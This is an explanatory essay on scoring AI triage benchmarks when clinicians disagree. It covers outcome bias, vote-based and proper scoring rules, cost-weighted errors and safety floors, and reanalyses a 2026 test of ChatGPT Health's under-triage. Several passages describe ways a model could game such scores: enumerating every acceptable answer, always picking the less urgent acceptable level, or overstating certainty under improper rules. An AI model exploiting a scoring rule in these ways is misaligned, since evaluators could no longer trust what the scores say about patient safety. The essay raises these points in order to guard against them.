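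In *The Effect of Pain on the Relationship Between Triage Acuity*, 45% of triage level 1 patients without pain needed admission, compared with 29% of those in severe pain. Severe pain can be a good reason to see someone quickly even if treatment soon relieves it.

### Triage changes the outcome

Physicians' habits affect the record as well. Sax and colleagues cite evidence that emergency physicians' admission rates and use of resources can vary twofold. The same triage decision by a nurse can therefore count as "correct" or "over-triage" depending on which physician is on duty.

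Physicians' testing habits can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. In the first Kaiser Permanente study, Black patients were 18% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged and 5% more likely to be over-triaged, after adjustment for other factors. Biased triage could explain both figures, but so could a mix of biased triage and differences in testing. If physicians ordered fewer tests for Black patients with the same illness, the program would classify more of them as over-triaged even if the nurses had treated everyone alike.

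The triage note can influence which tests a physician orders. UCLA Health describes a study of patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. When the recorded reason for the visit mentioned heart failure, physicians were a third less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Yet patients whose recorded reason mentioned heart failure were just as likely to turn out to have an embolism within 30 days as those whose reason did not. Anyone who judged urgency by the number of tests would have rated otherwise similar patients differently because of a few words in the note.

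Suzuki (2024), in *Essays in Microeconomics*, measured a similar effect for a telephone advice line, which is closer to what a chatbot does. Some nurses send more callers to the emergency department than others, so a borderline caller's advice depends partly on who answers. Suzuki used these differences to estimate the effect of an emergency visit. For borderline callers, an emergency visit raised the chance of hospital admission within three days by 5.3 percentage points, with no difference in short-term mortality. Some of these patients were admitted only because a nurse had sent them in, yet their admission would seem to confirm that the nurse was right.

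Successful treatment can make a needed referral look unnecessary when the outcome measured is death or intensive care. If 100 patients each have an 8% chance of an emergency and all go to hospital, we would expect eight emergencies. If prompt treatment keeps six of those eight patients out of intensive care, the records show only two bad outcomes, and the other 98 referrals look unnecessary. Counting urgent treatments instead would include those six, but it would also include any patients whom a cautious physician treated unnecessarily.

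### A good outcome does not make the referral wrong

Even if treatment had no effect, 92 of these 100 patients would have been fine at home. If each patient's outcome determines the right answer, an AI that tells all 100 to stay at home scores 92%, and one that sends them all to hospital scores 8%. Most emergency physicians would consider the first AI reckless because they accept so few missed heart attacks.

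ESI level 2 is for patients who might deteriorate, and most of them don't. The rates Sax and colleagues published imply that only about one in nine patients at levels 1 and 2 had a lifesaving or critical intervention. Some of the others were over-triaged, but for many of them a quick assessment was the right precaution.

The reverse mistake is to blame a decision because it turned out badly. Relias Media's *Determining the Reliability of a Triage Tool in Med/Mal Litigation* describes two hypothetical patients who both receive the correct ESI level. A scan shows that the blood supply to one patient's bowel is failing, and that patient needs same-day surgery and intensive care. The other patient has a different outcome, but the triage was equally good in both cases.

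Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish two ways that knowing an outcome can affect how people judge a decision. It can make the outcome seem more probable than it was, and it can make the decision seem worse even when people know the probability. Reviewers who are given the correct figure of 8% might therefore still condemn a clinician whose patient was in that 8%.

Knowing the outcome can influence expert reviewers too. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret the chest X-ray differently from those who don't. The site recommends that reviewers judge the process of care without learning the outcome. The physicians in Porto Alegre knew the outcomes when they assigned their levels, so those levels partly reflect what became clear later.

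### Patients whose outcome nobody knows

Hospital records leave out people who never came to the hospital. This matters much more when studying a chatbot than when studying hospital nurses, because people who follow the chatbot's most dangerous advice, to stay at home, may never appear in the records.

Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 50 of them have an emergency. The chatbot tells 40 of the 50 to go to hospital, so its sensitivity is 80%. All 40 go, and so do four of the ten it missed. Hospital records therefore include 44 emergencies, 40 of which the chatbot referred, so its sensitivity seems to be 91%. If the other six had trusted the chatbot less and gone to hospital, its measured sensitivity would have dropped to 80%.

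Following up everyone who used the chatbot would solve this, but it is expensive, and the people hardest to reach may include those who became seriously ill.

An invented patient, such as the one with asthma in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, has no outcome to check. At best, the guidelines behind the physicians' answer rest on outcomes in similar real patients. A test designer could instead write vignettes from real records, include only what was known at triage, and check answers against what later happened to the patient, though the records would still cover only people who sought care.

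### Where outcomes help

Outcomes are most useful for clear emergencies. If a patient needed a breathing tube soon after arrival and the triage notes already showed severe distress, a "not urgent" rating in the reference standard is almost certainly wrong. An intervention in the first hour is more likely to reflect the patient's condition at triage than one ten hours later.

Outcomes can also test a panel's estimates of risk, with enough similar patients. If one clinician puts the chance of an emergency at 4% and another at 12%, they expect 40 and 120 emergencies among 1,000 such patients, and careful follow-up would show who is closer. A confirmed diagnosis is the best outcome to count, because successful treatment doesn't erase it. But follow-up won't settle a disagreement between clinicians who agree on the risk and differ only on how much risk justifies a referral. Research like Suzuki's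 can help them a little by estimating what borderline patients gain from a referral, though they still have to decide whether the gain is worth the burden.

A panel should record its answers before anyone looks at the outcomes. If it later reviews cases that turned out badly, the designer should mix them with uneventful ones and hide which are which. The designer can also measure the effect of hindsight by preparing two versions of each case that are identical except for how badly the patient was harmed. If clinicians rate the same triage decision differently in the two versions, knowing the outcome is affecting their answers. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011) summarizes a trial that used this method with anaesthesia cases.

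Outcomes can provide the verified cases that latent class models need. For an advice line or a chatbot, that means contacting a random sample of users, including people it told to stay at home. Even then, hospital admission would be a poor test, because someone who stayed at home with a heart attack and survived was never admitted.

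## How can a score allow for more than one defensible answer?

Clinicians still disagree about some vignettes even after the designer has corrected mistakes, added missing facts and checked what happened to similar patients. Suppose ten clinicians read one of these vignettes. Six say "emergency department now", four say "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", and nobody chooses anything less urgent. If the designer includes only the majority's answer in the answer key, an AI that agrees with the four gets the same mark as an AI that tells the patient to stay at home.

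### One vignette, four scoring rules

Majority match gives 1 point for the most popular answer and nothing for any other. Share of votes scores each answer by the fraction of clinicians who chose it. Script concordance, a method from medical education, divides an answer's votes by the votes for the most popular answer. An acceptable range gives full credit to every answer that the designer considers defensible, which in this example are the two that received votes.

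| AI's answer | Majority match | Share of votes | Script concordance | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 0 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the ten clinicians' own answers | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1 |

The clinicians themselves average only 60% when scored by how often they match the majority answer, although perhaps none of them made a mistake. Majorities can hide a lot of dissent in practice. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel of pathologists reached a majority on 90.9% of 792 cases but was unanimous on only 53.5%. For non-invasive melanomas, it was unanimous on 10 of 73.

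An answer's share of the votes is the chance that it matches a randomly chosen member of the panel. But the best possible score varies from vignette to vignette. An AI that averages 60% might have given the most popular answer to every vignette in a set like this one, or it might have failed 40% of a set on which the whole panel agreed. Script concordance avoids this problem by making 1 the maximum score for every vignette. But it gives full credit to both answers when the panel splits five to five, so a high score may be weak evidence of skill if many vignettes are evenly split.

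An acceptable range is the easiest rule to explain, and the test of ChatGPT Health used ranges for some of its vignettes. It is the only one of the four rules that ignores how many clinicians chose each acceptable answer, so the score depends heavily on which answers the designer includes in the range.

### Script concordance tests of language models

Medical schools use script concordance tests for questions on which experts may disagree. Each question describes a patient, adds a new piece of information and asks how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. Students usually answer on a five-point scale, from much less likely to much more likely. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the credit for each option depends on how many of them chose it. The panel can be small, as in *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* (Kaur, Singla and Mahajan, 2020),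 which used ten experts to score 170 students.

Even specialists fall well short of 100% on these tests. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), medical students averaged 51.6, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71.2 and radiation oncologists 76.7. The test separates beginners from experts, but a score of 77 doesn't mean a specialist's judgment is wrong 23% of the time.

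McCoy and colleagues applied the method to language models in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes a benchmark of 750 questions from ten datasets, with answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors) for comparison. The final study tested ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several datasets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

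The reasons for the low scores are more useful to a test designer. The models, especially those trained to reason step by step, chose the extreme options too often. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

To find this pattern, the researchers had to look at which options the models chose as well as their scores, because different errors can earn the same score. Suppose six of ten experts say that a test result makes a diagnosis "more likely", two say "much more likely" and two say "no change". An AI that answers "much more likely" has the direction right but overstates the effect, and one that answers "no change" misses the effect, yet both earn 2/6, or 0.33.

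An AI can also earn credit for an answer it reached through bad reasoning. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had medical students write down their reasoning for each answer, then compared it with the experts' reasoning. A triage benchmark could do the same with an AI, though a model's written explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

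### How uncertain is the vote itself?

A panel of ten clinicians is a small sample. If 60% of all clinicians would send the patient to hospital and the rest would wait 24 to 48 hours, a second panel of ten would have a majority for waiting about 17% of the time and a tie about 20% of the time. The same AI answer could therefore get a completely different score on the vignette with a different panel.

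In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) accounted for doubt about the right answer when measuring accuracy. They studied AI models that name the three most likely of 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the possible conditions for each case. The researchers used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities that could plausibly explain these rankings, rather than merging the rankings into one answer. They then counted how often the AI's three guesses included a set's most probable condition.

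In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) and melanoma. Model A's three guesses included hemangioma but not melanoma, and model B's included both. If the answer were fixed as hemangioma, both models would be right. When the score included the uncertainty, model A got 70% and model B got 100%. A second statistical model gave 52% and 99%, so the result depends partly on how the researchers interpret the rankings.

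At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had substantial uncertainty about the top condition. Overall accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of plausible answers, and the usual method of fixing one answer typically overstated accuracy. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the answers more certain on average, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level, so a triage designer can't rely on coarse categories to remove the disagreement.

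The same method applies to the six-to-four split. If every possible split between the two answers was equally plausible before the vote, there is a 73% chance that most clinicians favour the emergency department. An AI that gives that answer scores 0.73, and one that says 24 to 48 hours scores 0.27. With 60 votes out of 100, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.02. The extra votes make it nearly certain which answer is more popular, but 40% of clinicians still disagree with that answer.

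Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their adjusted accuracy mainly captures doubt about what the experts think and can miss ambiguity in the case itself. Two dermatologists who reviewed the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to ambiguity, such as inconclusive images and missing information. The researchers therefore also tested whether an AI's top two or three conditions matched the experts' top two or three. Scores were much lower, and the ranking of the AI models changed.

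A simpler approach is to use the vote share as a soft label, so that the vignette counts as 0.6 of an emergency and 0.4 of a non-emergency. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, do this for AI models that give each case a number instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for such models, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. If pᵢ is the vote share for case i, the soft version is:

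Soft AUROC = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺ × n⁻)

The sum covers every pair in which the AI ranks case j above case i. The vote shares add up to n⁺, and n⁻ is the number of cases minus n⁺.

Take three vignettes for which 100%, 60% and 0% of clinicians say "emergency". An AI that ranks them in that order scores (0.4 + 1 + 0.6) / (1.6 × 1.4), or 0.89. An AI that puts the disputed vignette above the unanimous one scores 0.71. With majority labels the first two vignettes are both simply "emergency", so both AIs would score 1. (Even the better order falls short of 1 in the soft version, because the disputed vignette is partly positive and partly negative and can't rank above itself.)

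Lionetti and colleagues compared ordinary and soft scores on nine medical imaging tasks, and the best model often depended on which score they used. For detecting a collapsed lung in one set of chest X-rays, ordinary AUROC explained less than half of the variation in soft AUROC (R² = 0.465), although for other tasks the two were almost interchangeable. Each comparison used only four models, so the individual figures are uncertain. Better evidence for soft scores is that the models' rankings were more consistent under them when the researchers resampled the experts' votes. Lionetti and colleagues ask benchmark creators to publish the raw votes, which would let others recalculate the scores under any of these rules.

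### Comparing an AI with the experts' own disagreement

Another way to avoid choosing one right answer is to ask whether an AI differs from clinicians more than they differ from each other. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed an early measure for tasks such as interpreting medical images. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, developed one for diagnosis. In its simplest form, it is:

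Relative score = average agreement between the AI and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts

A score above 1 means that the AI agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. In the six-to-four split, 21 of the 45 pairs of clinicians agree, or 47%. An answer of "emergency department" matches 60% of the clinicians and scores 1.29. An answer of "24 to 48 hours" scores 0.86, and "stay home" scores 0.

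Kopanichuk and colleagues had seven resident physicians read 360 written conversations with patients and give up to three diagnoses for each. They compared eight language models with these physicians. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 1.15 for its first diagnosis and 1.16 for its list of three. GPT-4o scored 1.13 on both, and Llama-405B scored 0.88 and 0.92.

A model can exceed 1 just by giving the most typical answer, as the 1.29 shows, so DeepSeek-V3's score of 1.15 does not mean that it is a better diagnostician than the physicians. The relative score also does not use the right diagnosis, which was known in half of the conversations because an expert had played a patient with a disease chosen in advance.

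The full measure also has a "hardness" setting, H, from 0 to 1:

Relative score = [(1 − H) × AI's best agreement with any expert + H × AI's average agreement] / [(1 − H) × lowest agreement between any two experts + H × experts' average agreement]

At H = 1, the score is the simple ratio above. At H = 0, it compares the AI's highest agreement with any expert to the lowest agreement between any two experts, which is very lenient. Suppose two careful clinicians agree on 80% of cases, and a careless third agrees with each of them on 30%. An AI that agrees with each of the three on 40% of cases scores 1.33 at H = 0 but 0.86 at H = 1. Kopanichuk and colleagues treat a score above 1 at H = 0 as a sign that a model is worthy of joining the experts, but in this example the score exceeds 1 only because one expert is unreliable.

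As with the chest X-rays described earlier, an AI can look like an expert on contested cases even if it is much worse on clear ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agree.

A test set can end up with too many contested cases by accident. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with individual dermatologists by leaving one dermatologist out at a time. The public dataset did not clearly separate the three dermatologists' diagnoses, and the researchers could reconstruct them for only 78 of 318 cases. The dermatologists had been less confident and had agreed less on those 78 cases than on the 240 left out, which probably made it easier for a model to seem comparable to a dermatologist. Publishing each clinician's answers separately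 would have avoided the problem.

A good average can also hide a weakness where it matters most. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an AI grader with the majority of three physicians, and each physician with the other two, using a fourth to break ties. The grader had a macro F1 of 0.930, against an average of 0.904 for the physicians. But for detecting critical errors, the grader scored 0.906 and the physicians 0.930. That difference is well within the margin of error, but a safety benchmark needs a larger sample for this comparison more than for any other.

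### Scoring probabilities

An AI that must choose one answer cannot show that the choice was close. The test designer can instead ask for a probability, but the scoring rule has to reward accurate probabilities.

A scoring rule rewards false certainty if it gives the AI as much credit as the probability it assigned to the answer a clinician gave. Suppose 60% of clinicians would say "emergency department", and the AI states the probability of that answer as q. If the designer checks q against the answer of one randomly chosen clinician, the AI's average credit is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. The AI therefore gets the most credit on average by stating 100%, although the true share is 60%.

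A proper scoring rule gives the best average score for stating the true probability. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both.

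| Probability the AI states | Average credit, natural-looking rule | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | Infinite |

If the true probability is p and the AI states q, the average Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how divided the clinicians are, and the AI cannot change it. The second term is zero only if the AI states the true probability.

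A proper scoring rule only encourages accurate predictions of the outcome the designer scores them against. If the designer uses clinicians' votes, the AI has to predict clinicians' opinions. To score the AI's estimate of a patient's medical risk, the designer needs to know which patients had an emergency, and invented vignettes have no real patients to check.

The Brier score also penalizes an AI surprisingly little for ignoring small risks. For patients with an 8% chance of an emergency, an AI that predicts 8% has an average penalty of 0.0736, while one that predicts 0% has a penalty of 0.08, which is hardly worse. Yet the second AI would keep all of these patients at home. The logarithmic score would give it an infinite penalty if any of them had an emergency.

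### When one mistake costs more than the other

Most people would accept several needless hospital visits to avoid one missed emergency. Suppose a designer decides that a missed emergency costs ten times as much as a needless visit. If the chance of an emergency is p, keeping the patient at home has an average cost of 10p, and sending them to hospital has an average cost of 1 − p. Hospital is the better advice when:

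10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11, which is about 9%

If a missed emergency is R times as bad as a needless visit, the risk threshold for referral is 1/(1 + R). The clinician who refers anybody above 5% is acting as if R were 19, and the clinician with the 10% threshold as if R were 9. For a patient with an 8% risk, staying at home is slightly better if R is 10, and going to hospital is slightly better if R is 12.

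A designer can base the range of acceptable answers on the referral thresholds that clinicians can defend. If they can defend any threshold between 5% and 10% risk, then referring and not referring are both acceptable for a patient whose risk is between those limits. Above 10%, only a referral is acceptable, and below 5%, a referral is over-triage.

The same penalties can turn a whole set of results into one number. The table uses the earlier example of 2,000 vignettes, 400 of them emergencies, in which the AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

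| Source of advice | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Cost if R = 10 | Cost if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 80 | 280 | 2,080 |
| Single clinician | 60 | 80 | 680 | 6,080 |
| Send everyone to hospital | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Send nobody | 400 | 0 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The AI is easily the best with a ratio of 10, but sending everyone to hospital beats it with a ratio of 100. The designer should choose a ratio before seeing the results and show how the ranking changes with other ratios. A scale with four levels also needs a penalty for each combination of advice and patient. Waiting 48 hours might be almost as bad as staying at home for a heart attack, but much better than staying at home for a worsening skin infection.

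Weighting errors by severity also magnifies mistakes in the reference standard. Scored against the single clinician's answers, the AI appears to miss 93 emergencies and send 133 people to hospital needlessly. If a missed emergency counts 10 times as much as a needless hospital visit, the AI's weighted error total appears to be 1,063 instead of 280, mostly because the clinician's false alarms are counted as emergencies the AI missed.

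### Why a vote share is not a risk

The same split vote can come from very different risks, so six votes in ten for referral don't imply a 60% chance of an emergency. Suppose all ten clinicians put the patient's risk at 8%, but six refer patients above 5% and the other four refer only above 10%. They will vote six to four for referral, even though 92 in 100 patients at that risk have no emergency.

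Suppose instead that the vignette either is or is not an emergency, and that the ten clinicians err independently, with the sensitivity (85%) and specificity (95%) from the earlier examples. Six false alarms on one vignette would be extremely unlikely, so the chance of an emergency is over 99.9%. A vote of six to four could therefore mean a risk of 8% or of over 99.9%, depending on why the clinicians disagree.

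Using vote shares as risks would also distort the reference standard. With a threshold of 9%, one vote out of ten would make "emergency department" the right answer, so the most cautious clinician would decide the answer for each vignette. This is the "either" rule with ten clinicians instead of two. A designer who wants to use cost weights therefore needs the clinicians' risk estimates as well as their votes.

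### How to keep a flexible score from excusing dangerous advice

An acceptable range can become too wide. If one vote is enough to make an answer acceptable, adding clinicians can only widen the range. Suppose each clinician has a 5% chance of choosing an unreasonably low level by mistake. At least one of ten will do so on 40% of vignettes, and at least one of 34 on 83%. The 34 Swedish ambulance nurses used all four colours in nine of 30 cases, so a rule based on single votes would accept any answer in those nine. Requiring at least two votes out of ten would reduce the share of vignettes where such a mistake is accepted from 40% to 9%, but it would also exclude a correct answer that only one clinician chose.

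Even with a sensible range of acceptable answers, an AI that always chose the less urgent of two would get full marks, though it would be less cautious than almost any clinician. Evaluators should therefore also report how often the AI and clinicians each choose the less urgent answer. Readers could then see, for example, that the AI does so 95% of the time and clinicians 40% of the time.

The designer also has to stop an AI from giving every answer in the range in one reply. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician writing as allenlimd criticizes a test of treatment decisions that awarded points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong ones. An AI could earn most of the points by listing everything. In triage, a reply that recommends the emergency department but adds that waiting two days would also be fine shouldn't get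 credit for both.

Scores based on votes have a different weakness, because they reward popular answers. An AI gets the highest average score from share of votes or script concordance by always predicting the most common answer, whatever the patient needs. If nine of ten clinicians overlook the raised carbon dioxide in the asthma vignette and choose "24 to 48 hours", an AI that notices it and gives the same answer as the tenth clinician earns a script concordance score of only 1/9, or 0.11.

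If the clinicians compared reasons before their votes were counted, the lone clinician could point out the carbon dioxide. But this doesn't help when everyone overlooks the same danger, because none of the vote-based rules can credit an answer that no clinician chose.

For the clearest dangers, the designer can set a safety floor, which is the least urgent answer that can earn any credit. The designer should base the floor on a written guideline or on outcomes in similar patients, and fix it before counting the votes. In the six-to-four split, a floor at "24 to 48 hours" leaves all the scores in the first table unchanged. But if one of the four had said "stay home", the floor would reduce that answer's script concordance score from 0.17 to zero. For the asthma patient, a designer who accepted the physicians' reasoning about respiratory failure could set the floor at "emergency department".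 Waiting 24 to 48 hours would then earn nothing, even if nine of ten clinicians chose it.

The floor is a judgment and can be wrong, so it makes sense to use it only where the case for urgent care is strong. If the designer sets a high floor for every doubtful vignette, the floor becomes another single right answer. An average can also hide failures, since an AI that falls below the floor on 3% of vignettes could still score 97%, so the number of failures should be reported separately, along with the rate of over-triage. An AI that sent everyone to hospital would never fall below the floor, but in the example of 2,000 vignettes it would send 1,600 people there unnecessarily.

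## What did the 2026 test of ChatGPT Health measure?

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure comes from 64 replies about two patients, and most of the errors were about the asthma patient described earlier. Because the researchers published their vignettes and results, others can work out how much of the 52% depends on the reference standard, the answer format and the choice of cases.

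### How the test worked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their main data from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 scenarios, which ranged from a sore throat to suspected appendicitis. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

The researchers then wrote 16 variants of each vignette. They varied the patient's sex and race, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient repeated a misleading remark, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. They put each of the 960 resulting prompts into a new conversation. They instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its advice in up to 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to choose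 even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Ramaswamy and two co-authors, all physicians, set the reference standard using guidelines that Ramaswamy had compiled, with 85 citations in all. They accepted a single level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half. Fleiss' kappa for their independent ratings was 0.90, far higher than in most of the triage studies described earlier. They all worked from the same guidelines, though, and could choose a range when torn between two levels. The kappa is good evidence that they applied shared sources consistently, but much weaker evidence that three outside physicians would have chosen the same levels.

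These are the results for the vignettes with a single accepted answer:

| Accepted answer | Scenarios | Replies | Under-triaged | Correct | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | | 35% | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 52% | 48% | |

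Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health is biased towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because its training data contained few extreme cases. The results fit that explanation, but each level had only two to five scenarios.

The patient's race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect. In the vignette about diabetic ketoacidosis with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time. In the vignettes with two accepted answers, misleading remarks increased departures from the usual letter from 3% to 13% of replies. Of these shifts, 21 of 40 were towards less urgent care, a narrow majority despite the emphasis on that direction in the abstract.

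### The two patients behind the 52%

The two emergency scenarios are the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The patient with ketoacidosis is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and feels very thirsty and slightly sick, but is alert and can keep down sips of water. In the version with laboratory results, blood glucose is 320 mg/dL and pH is 7.31.

Reviewers for the journal noticed how few emergencies the test contained, so the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection. Ramaswamy and colleagues report the number of under-triaged replies for each scenario:

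| Scenario | With measurements | Symptoms and history only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

All 33 under-triaged replies chose C. For diabetic ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department in 27 of 32 replies. News coverage did not always make this clear. Healthcare Brew (2026), for example, reported that ChatGPT Health "didn't tell patients experiencing diabetic ketoacidosis" to go to hospital.

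The 64 replies were to 16 near-copies of each of four vignettes, which describe only two patients. The error rate was 88% for one patient and 16% for the other, so the 52% average gives little idea of what would happen with a third patient. That average would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if the replies were about 64 different emergencies.

Including the textbook emergencies lowers the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. The researchers chose these cases for being easy to recognize, so the lower rate isn't a better estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. Adding four more like them would lower it to 10% without any change in the AI. The researchers ran these cases on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may have updated the model.

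Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will develop. This is plausible for the asthma patient, but diabetic ketoacidosis fits less well, since the AI got it right 84% of the time.

### What other labels would do to the result

The physicians chose D for the asthma patient because the measurements pointed to impending respiratory failure, and they cite an American asthma action plan and a British guideline. For the patient with diabetes, they point out that the laboratory results meet the diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis, which requires emergency treatment even when mild. They write that no experienced clinician would delay care in either case.

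In one reply, ChatGPT Health described the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

The other asthma vignette leaves out the carbon dioxide, the oxygen level and the peak flow, so the physicians' reason can't justify D there. The only support for D in this version is hours of wheezing and repeated use of an inhaler without full relief. Fifteen of the 28 asthma errors come from this version.

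The researchers accepted both C and D for 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis, a suspected blood clot in the leg, and black stools in someone taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, a sign of bleeding in the gut. ChatGPT Health's replies to these were acceptable 99.5% of the time. The next table recalculates the under-triage rate with the same replies and different choices about what counts as an emergency:

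| Cases for which only D is accepted | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis (as published) | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| The same, except asthma without measurements | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Ketoacidosis only | 5 of 32 | 16% |
| Ketoacidosis and the textbook emergencies | 5 of 160 | 3% |
| Asthma, ketoacidosis and all 12 scenarios labelled "C or D" | About 314 of 448 | 70% |

The last row shows that different labels could also make the AI look worse. When the physicians accepted both C and D, ChatGPT Health chose C about 73% of the time. A stricter panel might well have accepted only D for suspected appendicitis or internal bleeding, though probably not for all 12 scenarios. We can't tell whether 73% is unusually high without knowing how often clinicians would choose C for the same vignettes.

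The over-triage figure has similar problems. For the sore throat, the accepted answer is A whether or not the vignette includes a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. With the negative result, ChatGPT Health always chose A. Without it, 13 of 16 replies advised seeing a doctor, partly to test for strep, and all 13 count as over-triage. So do the 31 of 32 replies that advised a young adult with rectal bleeding to see a doctor. Across the four scenarios labelled A, the over-triage rate was 34% with measurements and 95% without. Some of the over-triage in the second group would be reasonable caution, given the missing information.

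### Objections from reviewers and OpenAI

The journal's reviewers raised several of these points before publication. One wrote that the prompts did not resemble what a real patient would ask, and suggested letting the AI answer freely, then sorting its answers into levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the results reproducible. They had not tried any other wording, and they added the forced choice to their list of limitations.

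Another reviewer argued that people in an emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The researchers answered that some people will ask anyway, and that even rare failures can harm many people when a product has millions of users. A reviewer also objected that the AI had not really been tested 960 times, because the variants barely changed its answers, and the researchers agreed. They also acknowledged in the article that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other emergencies.

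In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers called their error rates a likely "lower bound" because real users give less complete information than the vignettes contain. The published article says more cautiously that performance with incomplete information is "unlikely to be superior". Even that goes beyond the evidence, because under-triage in the two emergency scenarios was slightly more common with measurements (56%) than without (47%). The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think more complete information made the emergencies easier.

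A reviewer also asked whether users could spot mistakes from the AI's stated confidence. Confidence averaged 79% for correct replies and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict accuracy once the researchers adjusted for differences between vignettes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

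OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study did not reflect how health conversations usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI also told Pulse Today that it welcomed independent research and continuously updates the model. The forced choice is unlike normal use, but that alone doesn't show whether normal use would be safer.

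### The same cases in other formats

David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera tested the effect of the format in a March 2026 preprint. They later expanded it into *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which contains two experiments. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

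For the March experiment they had AI models write 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, rather than using the original vignettes. Five models gave the expected level 63.6% of the time under exam-like rules and 70.1% when they answered ordinary patient messages freely. The largest effect was in an asthma case, which the researchers gave to each model 25 times in each format:

| Model | Advised emergency care, forced letter | Advised emergency care, free text |
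|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
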